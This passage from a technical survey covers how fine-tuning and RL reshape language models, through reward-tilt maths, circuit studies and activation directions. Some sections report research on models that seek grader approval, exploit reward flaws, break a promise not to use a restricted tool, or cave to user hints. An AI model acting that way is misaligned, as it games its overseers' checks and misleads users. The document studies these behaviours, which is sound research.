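| 0.05 | over 99.99% | 99.8% |

The log odds of the correct answer rise linearly with $1/\beta$, even though its share of outputs barely moves at first and then climbs steeply.

The same calculation can be applied to a training run. If a developer applies the tilt at $\beta=1$, takes the result as the new reference model and repeats, the factors multiply, so ten rounds at $\beta=1$ give the same result as one round at $\beta=0.1$. The correct answer's share is 2.7% after one round, 60% after five and 99.6% after ten. Someone who tested the model only before and after training would see it go from almost always wrong to almost always right.

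### Supervised fine-tuning in the same form

Supervised fine-tuning has no reward, but Li and Liu show how to construct one. If training succeeds perfectly, the model's answers follow the distribution of the examples, $p_{\text{demo}}$. The tilt formula produces exactly that distribution when

$$R_{\text{SFT}}(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{p_{\text{demo}}(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}.$$

With $\beta=1$, an answer that is 50 times as common among the examples as in the base model's output has an implied reward of $\log 50$, or about 3.9. No developer computes this number. Li and Liu caution that it is a way of interpreting the result of training.

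The reading fails when the examples contain an answer to which the base model gives zero probability, because the ratio then divides by zero. Li and Liu treat this as the boundary between bringing out an ability and creating one. In practice a softmax never outputs exactly zero, so a language model never reaches the boundary. If an answer has a base probability of $10^{-40}$ and makes up half of the examples, its implied reward is about 91, which is finite even though nobody would ever have sampled that answer. Li and Liu therefore ask what a model can produce within a practical number of attempts.

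The algebra is also too permissive, because it works for any two distributions that give non-zero probability to the same answers. Even a model that learned an invented language from scratch during fine-tuning would count as a reweighted base model. To rule anything out, the account needs a further claim, such as that the base model already gave the desired kind of answer at an observable rate, or that equally rewarded answers keep the same odds relative to each other.

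### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known version of the stronger claim is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*, a study of supervised fine-tuning. According to this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with users. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, without reinforcement learning, on only 1,000 prompts and answers, 750 from online forums and similar sites and 250 written by hand. Human judges rated the model's answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

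Adding 30 example dialogues raised the share of excellent replies in multi-turn conversation from 45% to 76%. Thirty dialogues seem too few to teach a network to hold a conversation if it had no such ability beforehand.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had a chat model write an answer, then checked how highly the base model ranked each token of it, given the same preceding text. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version, the chat model's token was the base model's first choice about 78% of the time and among its top three about 92% of the time. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as those in greetings, transitions and safety disclaimers. The researchers also got assistant-like answers from base models by prompting them with as few as three examples.

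The tilt formula predicts this kind of pattern. Applied one token at a time, it becomes

$$q^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=p_0(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,\frac{Z(x,y_{\le t})}{Z(x,y_{<t})},$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, $y_{\le t}$ is the answer including the new token, and $Z$ is now the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ over the base model's ways of finishing the text. If a choice of token has no effect on the reward that follows, the ratio is 1 and the token's probability stays put. Suppose, in the 1% example, that every correct answer opens by naming the unknown quantity, which the base model does 10% of the time, and that a tenth of the answers with this opening are correct. At $\beta=0.1$, the probability of that opening rises from 10% to 99.6%, while tokens that make no difference to correctness keep their old probabilities.

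But agreement on most tokens is weaker evidence than it looks. The base model in this comparison always continues text that the chat model wrote, so the chat model has already made the important choices. Small differences also compound. In a 300-token answer, 8% of tokens is 24 tokens. If the base model gave each of those a probability of 1%, it would produce all 24 with probability $10^{-48}$. Any particular long text is improbable, though, and many others might serve equally well. The relevant quantity is the total probability of all good answers, which token agreement doesn't measure.

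Later work narrowed the hypothesis. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) reported that human raters liked models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers, but targeted tests showed little improvement on tasks that the training data didn't cover well. The models had learned ChatGPT's style, and the raters had rewarded it. This fits the idea that a small amount of fine-tuning mostly teaches style, but it also shows that human preference is a poor measure of ability, including in the LIMA experiment.

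Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, varied the number of fine-tuning examples. A handful was enough for style, but scores on mathematics and multi-step reasoning kept improving with more examples, roughly along a power law. They also found that fine-tuned models could learn new facts and reason with them. The hypothesis therefore holds up fairly well for style but poorly as an account of everything fine-tuning does. However, steady improvement with more data doesn't refute reweighting in general, since a larger data set could also reweight existing outputs more strongly.

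### Finding skills by random search

More recent evidence that useful behaviour lies close to the base model comes from a simple method in *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026). They made many copies of a model, added random noise to the weights of each, scored the copies on a small training set, and had the best ones vote on answers, all without computing gradients. A vote among 50 copies mostly matched or beat standard post-training methods, including the RL algorithms PPO and GRPO, for the same amount of training computation. The tests covered mathematics, code, story writing and chemistry, with models of up to 8 billion parameters.

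Random noise contains no information about chemistry, so the only information added about the task comes from the researchers' choice of which copies to keep. Choosing 50 out of 5,000 conveys at most about 400 bits, or 50 bytes, so any skill the voting copies show must come almost entirely from the original weights.

Gan and Isola also measured how often a random change helps. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the share of helpful changes rose with model size. Most of the helpful changes improved one task but made others worse.

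Some of the gain came from better formatting rather than better reasoning, which was also true of some of the standard methods. A vote among 50 copies takes 50 times as much compute as running a single model, and several of the starting models had already been instruction-tuned. The success of an altered network also doesn't prove that the unaltered one would have given the same answers at any useful rate. Still, the result counts against the view that gains on these benchmarks require training to build a skill piece by piece.

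### Selection among traits

Safety researchers often care less about single answers than about traits, such as whether a model cheats or thinks about how it will be graded. The formula extends to these. Let $s$ be the share of answers that show some trait, and let $\tau=1/\beta$ measure the strength of the tilt. Then

$$\frac{ds}{d\tau}=s(1-s)\left(\bar R_{\text{with}}-\bar R_{\text{without}}\right),$$

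where the two $\bar R$ terms are the current average rewards of answers with and without the trait. This is the replicator equation, which evolutionary biologists use for the spread of a type in a population. A trait spreads while it goes along with higher reward, whether or not anyone intended to reward it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay that treats RL as this sort of selection, adds that how common a pattern of thought is at the start affects how likely it is at the end.

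On a single prompt, though, selection can be weak. Suppose 1% of answers show a trait, and those answers are correct 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. Even a very strong tilt toward correct answers raises the trait's share only to about 1.2%, because once training has removed all the wrong answers, every remaining answer receives the same reward and selection no longer favors the trait.

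In an idealised model that adopts a trait once and applies it to every task, however, the trait's advantages multiply. Its share rises from 1% to about 49% across 25 such tasks, and to about 99% across 50. Training on varied tasks should therefore favour traits that help a little on every task over tricks that help a lot on one.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, formalises this kind of reasoning in a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The team checked the framework across several RL pipelines and models. The paper's stated aim is to provide measurements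 for comparing and testing the mostly qualitative arguments about why traits spread.

*Physics of RL* works through a simpler model of the same question. It sorts each attempt at a task into one of two kinds. In a reward-seeking attempt, the model reasons about how to get reward and acts on that reasoning. In any other attempt, it relies on "local skill", habits that work in one environment and may not carry over to others. The expected reward is

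$$p\,S+(1-p)\,L,$$

where $p$ is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt and $S$ and $L$ are the average rewards of the two kinds. All three quantities change during training. The outcome depends on the initial gap between $S$ and $L$, on how fast each improves with practice and on how well each transfers between environments.

If reward-seeking starts out rare but more successful, and transfers well while local skill hardly transfers, it takes over once the number of environments passes a critical value. This value is higher when reward-seeking starts out rarer. *Physics of RL* reports that the relation is close to a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the required number of environments by roughly the same factor. The required number grows more slowly in the idealised model above, where going from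 1% to one in a million only triples the number of tasks needed, from about 25 to about 76. An experiment that varied both the starting probability and the number of environments could distinguish between these two relations.

The essay acknowledges that its assumptions are strong. Real attempts don't divide neatly into two kinds, and local skills might also help a reward-seeker. The essay recommends testing such equations first on small models where researchers can set the skill gap and the transfer themselves.

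### Tracking one trait through a training run

A model that pursues its grader's approval behaves the same as one that pursues the intended goal, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell the two apart, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the causal effect of a model's beliefs about its grader on its behaviour, and changes those beliefs directly.

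They fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain coding style, for instance compact list comprehensions, while the developer prefers ordinary loops. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. The measure is

$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f),$$

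where $f$ is the style, $G_f$ means that the grader prefers it, and $D_{\neg f}$ means that the developer prefers the opposite. If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. Using two opposed authorities matters because a single set of documents might just make comprehensions more salient, or lead the model to infer that users like them too.

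Højmark and colleagues applied the method to saved stages of a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, without safety training. The grader gap trended upward from early to late stages. When they set other authorities against each other, such as users against the developer, the gaps stayed small and comparatively flat. In a test of honesty, the model promised not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded had a far larger effect on whether it kept its promise at the late stage than at the early stage.

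The team validated the measure on models whose dispositions they knew. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its reward had a gap of 86 points on comprehensions, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. They expect reward-seeking to grow as companies scale up RL.

Selection predicts a rising gap if reward-seeking attempts received higher rewards during the run. But a rising rate doesn't by itself show why it rose. To test the selection explanation, one could compare the rewards of attempts with and without the trait early in training, then use the difference to predict the later rate.

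The trend may also not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, using public versions from before and after RL with automatically checked answers, and found no effect. Olmo's training may have included fewer tasks on which thinking about the grader helps, or it may have been too short. Selection could explain either result, which is a reason to make predictions before the next training run.

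### From the ideal optimum to actual training

The tilt formula describes the optimum of the objective, which actual training may never reach. An RL algorithm can only reward an answer it has sampled. In the group-based method from the first section, an answer with a probability of 1% appears in fewer than 8% of groups of eight attempts. Every attempt in the other groups scores zero, so the model learns nothing from them. Larger runs can sample rarer behaviours. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports over 100 million attempts in four weeks of RL. In 100 million attempts, a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance on each attempt would appear about a hundred times, but one with a one-in-ten-billion chance would probably never appear.

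Gradient descent also favours what is already common. Take a toy model with one adjustable score for each of three answers: two correct ones, with probabilities of 3% and 1%, and a wrong one with 96%. Under the ideal tilt, the ratio between the correct answers stays at three to one. Under plain gradient ascent on the expected reward, each correct answer's score rises in proportion to its current probability, so the ratio grows. By the time the model is right 99% of the time, it is about 90 to one. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls dynamics of this sort "rich-get-richer". Real networks share weights between answers, so the exact figure won't carry over, but the formula does not describe a tuned model that has lost most of its variety among correct answers.

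The formula also doesn't describe what changes inside the network. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that the strongest direction of change in the weight matrices recovers over 99% of the improvement in reasoning that RL produced. *The Path Not Taken* reports that supervised fine-tuning acts on the principal weights, those most important to a matrix's strongest directions, while RL barely rotates those directions. The formula doesn't capture this difference, because it describes only outputs and fits both methods.

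## The view that fine-tuning switches, strengthens or covers existing circuits

According to the circuit account, pretraining builds the circuits for a behaviour. Fine-tuning then changes when those circuits run, how strongly they run, or how later layers use their output.

People often run four different claims together here. A simplified formula for what one circuit contributes to the output helps to separate them:

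$$\text{contribution}(x)=w\big(g(x)\,f(x)\big).$$

Here $f(x)$ is what the circuit computes for input $x$, $g(x)$ is how strongly $x$ activates the circuit, and $w$ is what later layers do with the result. Fine-tuning that *amplifies* the circuit raises $g$ on inputs that already activated it. *Triggering* the circuit in a new context raises $g$ on inputs where it was near zero. *Bypassing* the circuit lowers $g$ to near zero. *Covering* the circuit with a thin added layer changes only $w$.

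Experiments can tell these four claims apart. If later layers only cover a circuit, a probe on the middle layers should still find the old result, and removing a few components should bring the old behaviour back. If the circuit is bypassed, the old result should be missing from the activations until something activates the circuit again. If fine-tuning amplifies the circuit, the base model's components should work better inside the tuned model. If it changes what triggers the circuit, the same components should matter in both models but on different prompts. All four claims assume that $f$ itself stays roughly the same.

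### Wrappers over skills from pretraining

In 2023, Jain and colleagues argued that fine-tuning puts a thin cover over existing circuits, based on experiments with models small enough that they knew which skills each one had. They built some with Tracr, a tool that translates a short program directly into transformer weights. They trained others on strings from an artificial grammar, each preceded by markers that specified a task, such as counting a given letter.

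In the main experiment, a model learned in pretraining to count the letter "a" in a string, and the researchers fine-tuned it to count "b" instead. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more "b" than "a", so the model could get the right answer by counting "a" and adding one. Jain and colleagues call the old skill "weakly relevant" here because this shortcut fails on ordinary strings, whereas a strongly relevant skill would solve the new task in general.

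When pretraining had included very few examples of counting "b", the tuned model used the shortcut and lost its accuracy at counting "a". Deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the old skill and lowered accuracy on the new task. Linear probes could also still recover the number of "a"s from the model's intermediate layers. Jain and colleagues call the small added transformation a wrapper. Their pruning method looked for neurons whose removal would help the old task, so some recovery was likely, but deleting 15 neurons could hardly build a counter from scratch.

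They also retrained the tuned models on the original task. The old skill came back within 100 to 1,000 training steps where it was strongly relevant, and in about 3,000 where it was weakly relevant. A comparison model, which had started out counting "b" and had to learn to count "a", needed about 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. Weakly relevant skills therefore had a real but modest advantage over the comparison model.

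In a further test, researchers trained models to write short children's stories with features such as a plot twist, then fine-tuned them to leave twists out. One tuned model then put a twist in 12% of its stories, as did a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of training both to write twists, the tuned model included one in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. The tuned model had lost this lead by 3,000 steps, when the figures were 75% and 81%.

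The results depended heavily on the learning rate. Most of the clearest wrappers appeared when it was a hundredth of the pretraining rate. At a tenth of the pretraining rate, probes recovered less of a weakly relevant skill. In the Tracr models, the attention pattern changed when the learning rate was high and the data offered no shortcut. The wrapper account therefore fits fine-tuning best when the learning rate is low, especially if the model can easily reuse an old skill.

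### The same heads with better results

The standard example of amplification comes from *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024). Llama-7B, a Meta base model, read descriptions of the contents of seven boxes, such as "The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q", and then had to complete "Box F contains the". It was right 66% of the time. Two versions of the model, each fine-tuned only on arithmetic, were right 82% of the time.

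The researchers looked for the responsible attention heads with a method called path patching. They ran the model on a second prompt with different boxes and objects, then replaced the signal along one path between two components with its value from that run. If the probability of the right object fell sharply, the path mattered. Working backwards from the output, they arrived at a circuit of 72 heads in four groups:

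- one group collects information where the box's label first appears;
- another brings it to the same label in the question;
- a third moves it to the last token;
- the last group uses it to attend to the right object and raise that word's probability.

What travels along this chain is the object's position in the text, rather than its name or the box's label.

Prakash and colleagues tested whether the tuned models used the same circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output, then measuring how well the circuit's 72 heads performed alone. The tuned models included Vicuna-7B, which its developers had tuned on user conversations.

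| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of the 72 heads alone | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, low-rank update | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored at most 0.01. The 72 heads performed better inside the arithmetic models than in Llama-7B itself, as amplification predicts. Moving the circuit's activations from a tuned model into Llama-7B also improved Llama-7B's performance. The researchers attribute the gain mainly to better information about position.

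The last column overstates the old circuit's importance, though. Goat-7B gained 16 percentage points over Llama-7B, and the 72 heads alone account for only 7 of them. For FLoat-7B, they account for 6. So more than half of the improvement needed something outside the circuit that Prakash and colleagues found in the base model.

### Routing around toxic language

The bypass claim comes from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, where Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make a small model, GPT-2 medium, produce less toxic text. Their analysis depends on a way of writing the feed-forward part of a layer as a sum:

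$$\text{FF}(x)=\sum_i \phi(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i.$$

Each value vector $v_i$ makes certain words more likely. Its key vector $k_i$ determines when this happens, because the activation function $\phi$ outputs a large number only if the incoming activation $x$ points in a similar direction to $k_i$.

Lee and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish toxic from ordinary comments, then searched the network for value vectors similar to the probe's direction. Several of these vectors promoted insults and swear words. Subtracting one of them from the last layer's activations lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on prompts chosen to provoke offensive replies.

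They then fine-tuned the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, which lowered the score to 0.208. The toxic value vectors hardly changed, and every set of weights in the tuned model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to its original. But the toxic vectors were activated much less strongly, because many tiny changes in earlier layers had together shifted the residual stream away from the regions where the toxic keys respond. In the terms used above, $g$ fell and $f$ stayed intact.

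The researchers undid this by multiplying only seven of the toxic key vectors by ten, which made them respond to a wider range of activations. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, and the model didn't get worse at predicting ordinary text. However, the same change would probably make the original GPT-2 more toxic too. The result shows that the seven vectors can still promote toxic text after DPO, but it doesn't show that DPO lowered toxicity only by keeping them inactive.

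Jain and colleagues found small, localized wrappers, often in later layers. Lee and colleagues instead found changes across the network, and suggest that the training objective may explain the difference. DPO penalises departures from a reference model, which could favour many small changes over a few large ones, and ordinary supervised fine-tuning has no such penalty. Training several models that differ only in the strength of the penalty would test this explanation.

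### The heads behind cue-following

The studies above compare a model before and after one round of fine-tuning. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) follows one behaviour through the successive stages of post-training. A language model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly often switches to a wrong option if the prompt hints at it. The paper calls the hint a "cue" and the switch "caving".

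The experiments used four kinds of cue: a user's remark such as "I think the answer is B", an invented previous reply that the prompt presents as the model's own, an irrelevant statement about one of the wrong options, and a worked example that answers the same question incorrectly. Researchers usually treat these as separate biases.

To find the heads responsible, Gupta and colleagues took a question on which a model had caved. They replaced one head's output at the last token with its output on the same question without the cue, and checked whether the correct answer returned. They ranked the heads by how often this worked, then patched the top eight together on other questions. The eight heads reversed 92% of the switches in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B. Random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. (In Llama, a fifth of the test switches had also played a part in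 the ranking.)

To test whether the eight heads were just two for each kind of cue, the researchers repeated the ranking in two models with one kind of cue left out. The heads they selected still reversed 60% to 98% of the switches that the missing cue caused. The effect was weaker in the larger Qwen-2.5-14B, where the top eight heads reversed 44% of switches, and on questions with free-form answers, where patching the circuit reversed 16% in Gemma-2-2b and 7% in Llama-3.1-8B.

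Some of these heads, which the paper calls readers, attend mostly to the letter of the option named in the cue. Others, called writers, have a large effect on the answer but usually attend elsewhere.

#### Copying weights from the base model

If post-training had built cue-following into these heads, restoring their original weights should remove it. Gupta and colleagues tried this on the supervised fine-tuning stage of Tulu-3-8B, whose base model is Llama-3.1-8B. In three readers and three writers, they restored the base model's query weights, which determine what a head attends to, and its output weights, which determine what the head adds to the residual stream. On a fixed set of questions, the tuned model gave the cued wrong answer 80% of the time before the change and 81% to 82% of the time after it.

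To check whether this null result arose only because copying weights never does much, the researchers copied weights the other way, from the tuned model's first twelve layers into the base model. The base model's rate of cued answers in chat format rose from 21% to 90%. Copying only the feed-forward parts of the first two layers raised it to 57%. These results show that the method can detect a change, and they point to the early layers. Laubrock's experiments on authorship judgments also traced the responsible weights to early layers.

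However, a copied head still receives its input from the tuned layers around it. The experiment shows that the difference in caving doesn't lie in the query and output weights of these heads, but it doesn't rule out that post-training built something new.

#### Why comparisons in chat format mislead

Gupta and colleagues argue that many comparisons of base and tuned models exaggerate how much fine-tuning adds. These comparisons usually test both models in the chat template, where base models perform poorly. Four of the six base models that Gupta and colleagues tested answered only 11% to 16% of the questions correctly in that format, even without a cue, so these models had few correct answers to abandon when a cue was added.

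The Llama-3.1-8B base model already caved to cues in plain text, which both it and Meta's tuned version can read. On the 173 test items (a question paired with a cue) that both models answered correctly in plain text without the cue, the base model caved on 75% and the tuned model on 58%. In chat format, 40 items met the same condition. The base model caved on none of them and the tuned model on 48%, so the chat results alone would suggest that fine-tuning created the problem.

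Results with plain text were similar elsewhere. Fine-tuning significantly reduced caving in four of the six models. It raised caving in OLMo-2 from 33% to 43%, but the increase was not significant when the researchers scored the text the model wrote instead of the probabilities of the option letters.

Cue-following therefore exists before fine-tuning, and the remaining question is why it appears in chat. Very little training is enough to make it appear there. The researchers fine-tuned the Llama base model for 50 steps on about 200 generic assistant examples that contained no cues. In chat format, the tuned models gave the cued answer 86% to 94% of the time, compared with 80% for the full Tulu model, which had trained on 939,000 examples. Patching the eight heads from Meta's tuned Llama reversed 54% to 73% of the briefly tuned models' switches to the cued answer, while patching random heads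 reversed at most 3%. Fine-tuning on 200 examples of code had much the same effect on caving, though the eight heads explained less of it. The briefly tuned models were worse at the task itself, answering about half of the questions correctly without a cue, compared with 73% for the full Tulu model.

Some of the effect needs no training. Placing eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question raised the base model's rate of cued answers from 22% to 69%. This effect depended on the chat roles. On 41 items, drawn from 11 questions, the base model answered correctly without a cue whether or not the added text had chat roles. When the cue was present, the model caved on 46% of these items if the text had the roles and on none if it didn't. Patching three readers and three writers reversed 53% of the switches caused by the dialogue turns. This is the best evidence that the heads are ready before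 fine-tuning, because the experiment used only the base model's weights.

Of the four claims, the claim that fine-tuning triggers an existing circuit in a new context fits these results best. The conditioning account also fits, because dialogue turns are evidence that an assistant is speaking, and the network might respond to that evidence through the circuit.

#### Swapping attention between checkpoints

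Reinforcement learning (RL) seems to amplify the circuit's effect. Gupta and colleagues measured susceptibility, which is how much a cue raises the probability of the wrong option it names, in Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 models of several sizes. Susceptibility rose between the DPO checkpoint and the final RL checkpoint in 12 of 13 comparisons, significantly in 11. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter Tulu model, where RL had changed the weights 45 times less than in the 8-billion version.

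Post-training doesn't necessarily cause this rise. Meta's own tuned model starts from the same base as Tulu-3-8B, but its susceptibility is 0.15 to 0.16 lower than that of Tulu's final checkpoint.

To find out where the change happens, the researchers ran the same prompt through the DPO and RL checkpoints and recorded their attention patterns, meaning how much weight each head gives to each earlier token. They then ran one checkpoint again with the other's patterns in six layers, just below the lowest layer that holds a reader. Everything else used the checkpoint's own weights. The measure is

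$$M=\frac{S_{\text{swap}}-S_{\text{own}}}{S_{\text{other}}-S_{\text{own}}},$$

where $S$ is susceptibility. A value of 0 means that the swap did nothing, and 1 means that the checkpoint became as susceptible as the other one. For the cue in which a user suggests an answer, $M$ was 0.72 and 0.73 in Tulu-3-8B, depending on which checkpoint received the swap, and 0.61 and 0.62 in OLMo-2-7B. Answers to questions without a cue stayed correct.

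These are large shares of a small difference. On one set of Tulu questions, RL had raised susceptibility by 7.5 percentage points, so 70% of the increase is about five points. The tests also used only 57 questions for Tulu and 54 for OLMo.

Attention patterns depend on queries, computed at the current position, and keys, computed at earlier positions. Swapping the queries alone gave an $M$ of 0.54 to 0.57 in OLMo and 0.46 to 0.50 in Tulu. Much of the change is therefore in the six layers' queries.

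#### The rules that failed

Gupta and colleagues wrote pass-or-fail rules before running many of their tests, in a log without external timestamps, and they report thirteen rules that their results did not meet. The most important failure was in the attention swap, where the rule required the six chosen layers to have more than twice the effect of any control set that excluded those layers and the readers. In Tulu, two random control sets produced $M$ values of 0.63 and 0.74, about the same as the chosen layers.

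Both of those sets included layer 17, which holds Tulu's main writer head. The researchers noticed this only after seeing the results. They then drew 20 new random sets for each model that also avoided layer 17, and every one had an $M$ between −0.3 and 0.3. This suggests that swaps in the rest of the network don't reproduce the difference, but the decision to exclude layer 17 was based on results from the same questions. Swapping layer 17 alone gave an $M$ of 0.64 to 0.68, so in Tulu a swap outside the six layers can also reproduce the difference.

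Several other failures make the location less precise:

- In a related test, the researchers scaled one checkpoint's attention to the cue until its readers matched the other's. They required an $M$ of at least 0.6 in all four cases, and one reached only 0.51.
- When they scaled attention in one group of layers at a time, the six layers fell short of their target in one direction in OLMo.
- Scaling attention only at the reader heads should have produced a large effect. It produced a partial one in OLMo (0.36 to 0.37) and none in Tulu.
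- They expected no real effect from swapping the values, the content that attention copies, but in Tulu this gave 0.33 to 0.38.
- A fixed shift in the queries reached only 0.23 to 0.24 in OLMo, against a threshold of 0.3.
- With kinds of cue that had played no part in finding the heads, one random control in Tulu reached 0.47, above its limit of 0.3.
- In Tulu, the readers' attention to the cued letter did not rise significantly on the four standard cues.
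- In the OLMo base model, turning up attention to the cue in the six layers raised susceptibility at every step but the last.

The remaining four rules concerned very strong cues, step-by-step reasoning, models that retract an answer when a user objects, and models that the researchers could access only through an API. The failures don't undo the main effect of the swap, but they are evidence against the view that RL only strengthens the reader heads.

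### Other studies of successive stages

Three other studies that compare stages of post-training only partly agree with this picture. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) studied how OLMo-2 models represent instructions at the base, supervised and DPO stages. They took the activation at the last token of an instruction, such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym", and patched it into a prompt that contained only the adjective. This moved the right answer up the model's ranking of possible next words. Patching two layers at once often helped more than the separate gains from each layer added together, so methods that rank components one at a time may miss part of their effect.

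The base models already formed these instruction vectors, and probes could identify a vector's task with over 98% accuracy at every stage. This supports the circuit account. But Bigoulaeva and colleagues also conclude that a vector can select the right circuit in later layers only after instruction tuning. If so, fine-tuning goes slightly beyond triggering existing parts by adding a working connection between them. Their evidence for this conclusion comes only from 1-billion-parameter models, and they traced only the strongest attention links.

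*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses crosscoders to compare the features of two copies of the same base model, trained on the same mathematical data, one with reinforcement learning (RL) and the other with supervised fine-tuning. RL mostly kept the base model's features and changed their strength. Supervised fine-tuning produced many features specific to the tuned model and dropped some old ones. The RL results agree with Gupta and colleagues, but the supervised results suggest new structure.

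Shi and colleagues also searched for features that explain why RL on mathematics improved answers on other subjects. On questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right, they found 50 features in one model and 16 in another that were more active after RL in all five test subjects. Setting these features to a high value made the base models answer 12.5% to 56% of such questions correctly.

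The selection of questions inflates this result, because a model that starts with every answer wrong can only improve. Guessing among four options would be right about 25% of the time, and only the larger gains exceed that. Forcing random features to the same value would be a useful comparison.

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025), Zhang, Hao and colleagues estimated how much each connection between a model's components matters when the model solves mathematical problems. They multiplied the signal through each connection by the gradient of the loss, which approximates how much the loss would change without that connection. After RL on a model's own fresh answers, the average connection usually mattered more. In one setting with DeepSeek-Math, the average rose by about 19%. DPO had weak or inconsistent effects.

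The stronger signals are consistent with amplification. But Zhang and colleagues also found that importance was usually spread across more connections after RL, which we would not expect if training strengthened one small circuit. They compared supervised models with RL models and did not include the original base models, so we can't tell from their results whether any of the extra pathways date from pretraining.

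### What a search for old circuits can miss

The main objection to the circuit account is that researchers have chosen to study behaviours the base models could already produce, such as box tracking, toxic language and cue-following. Finding the same circuit behind such a behaviour before and after fine-tuning shows that the circuit survived, but not that fine-tuning added nothing else.

Prakash and colleagues identified a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that recovered 88% to 89% of the arithmetic-tuned models' accuracy. When they repeated the search from scratch in the tuned models, they found circuits of 175 heads, which contained most of the original one. They concluded that fine-tuning had inserted additional components into the circuit. The extra heads were already in the network before fine-tuning, but they had not been part of this circuit.

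Even a recovery of 100% would not rule out the possibility that fine-tuning built a second mechanism that does the same job as the first. The old circuit, tested alone, would still produce the right answers, so the test would not detect the new one. Removing the old circuit from the tuned model would be more informative, because any remaining performance would have to come from elsewhere.

Gupta and colleagues partly avoid the problem because they found their attention heads in tuned models and then looked for them in base models. But they copied back only some of the weights, so they claim only that post-training did not build the circuit they identified. That qualification matters because Shi and colleagues, whose comparison was not restricted to one known circuit, found features in their supervised models that the base model seemed to lack.

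A harder test would use a skill the base model lacks, such as using a tool whose syntax appears nowhere in its pretraining data. Researchers could search the tuned model for the components responsible, without using any base-model circuit as a guide, and then restore each one's base weights. If the skill survived, the changes that produced it must be elsewhere, perhaps in early layers that now activate existing circuits. If it disappeared, fine-tuning had changed the components themselves, and the existing-circuits view would need to explain what they computed before.

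## The view that fine-tuning shifts activity along a few directions

The many tiny weight changes that made Lee and colleagues' model less toxic added up to a shift in its activations. According to the direction account, much of fine-tuning works this way. Its effect resembles adding a vector to the base model's activations:

$$h'=h+\alpha v.$$

Here $h$ is an activation in the base model, $v$ is a fixed direction, and $\alpha$ sets how far fine-tuning moves $h$ along $v$. If $v$ came to represent a broad concept such as caution or sarcasm during pretraining, later layers will use it in many contexts, so one shift along $v$ could change behaviour on many subjects.

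In the strictest version of the account, $\alpha$ is the same for every token of every prompt. Looser versions let $\alpha$ depend on the input, or allow a few directions instead of one. A rank-one update to a weight matrix, $W'=W+ba^{\top}$, exactly fits the version with one direction and an input-dependent $\alpha$. For an input $h$, the update changes the matrix's output by $(a\cdot h)\,b$, so the direction $b$ is fixed and $\alpha=a\cdot h$ varies with the input.

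Researchers test a candidate direction with two interventions. They add $\alpha v$ to the original model and check whether the new behaviour appears. They also remove the direction from the tuned model, usually with

$$h'=h-(h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v,$$

where $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length one, and check whether the behaviour goes away. The first test shows whether the direction is sufficient for the behaviour, and the second whether the tuned model depends on it.

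### The toxic persona feature

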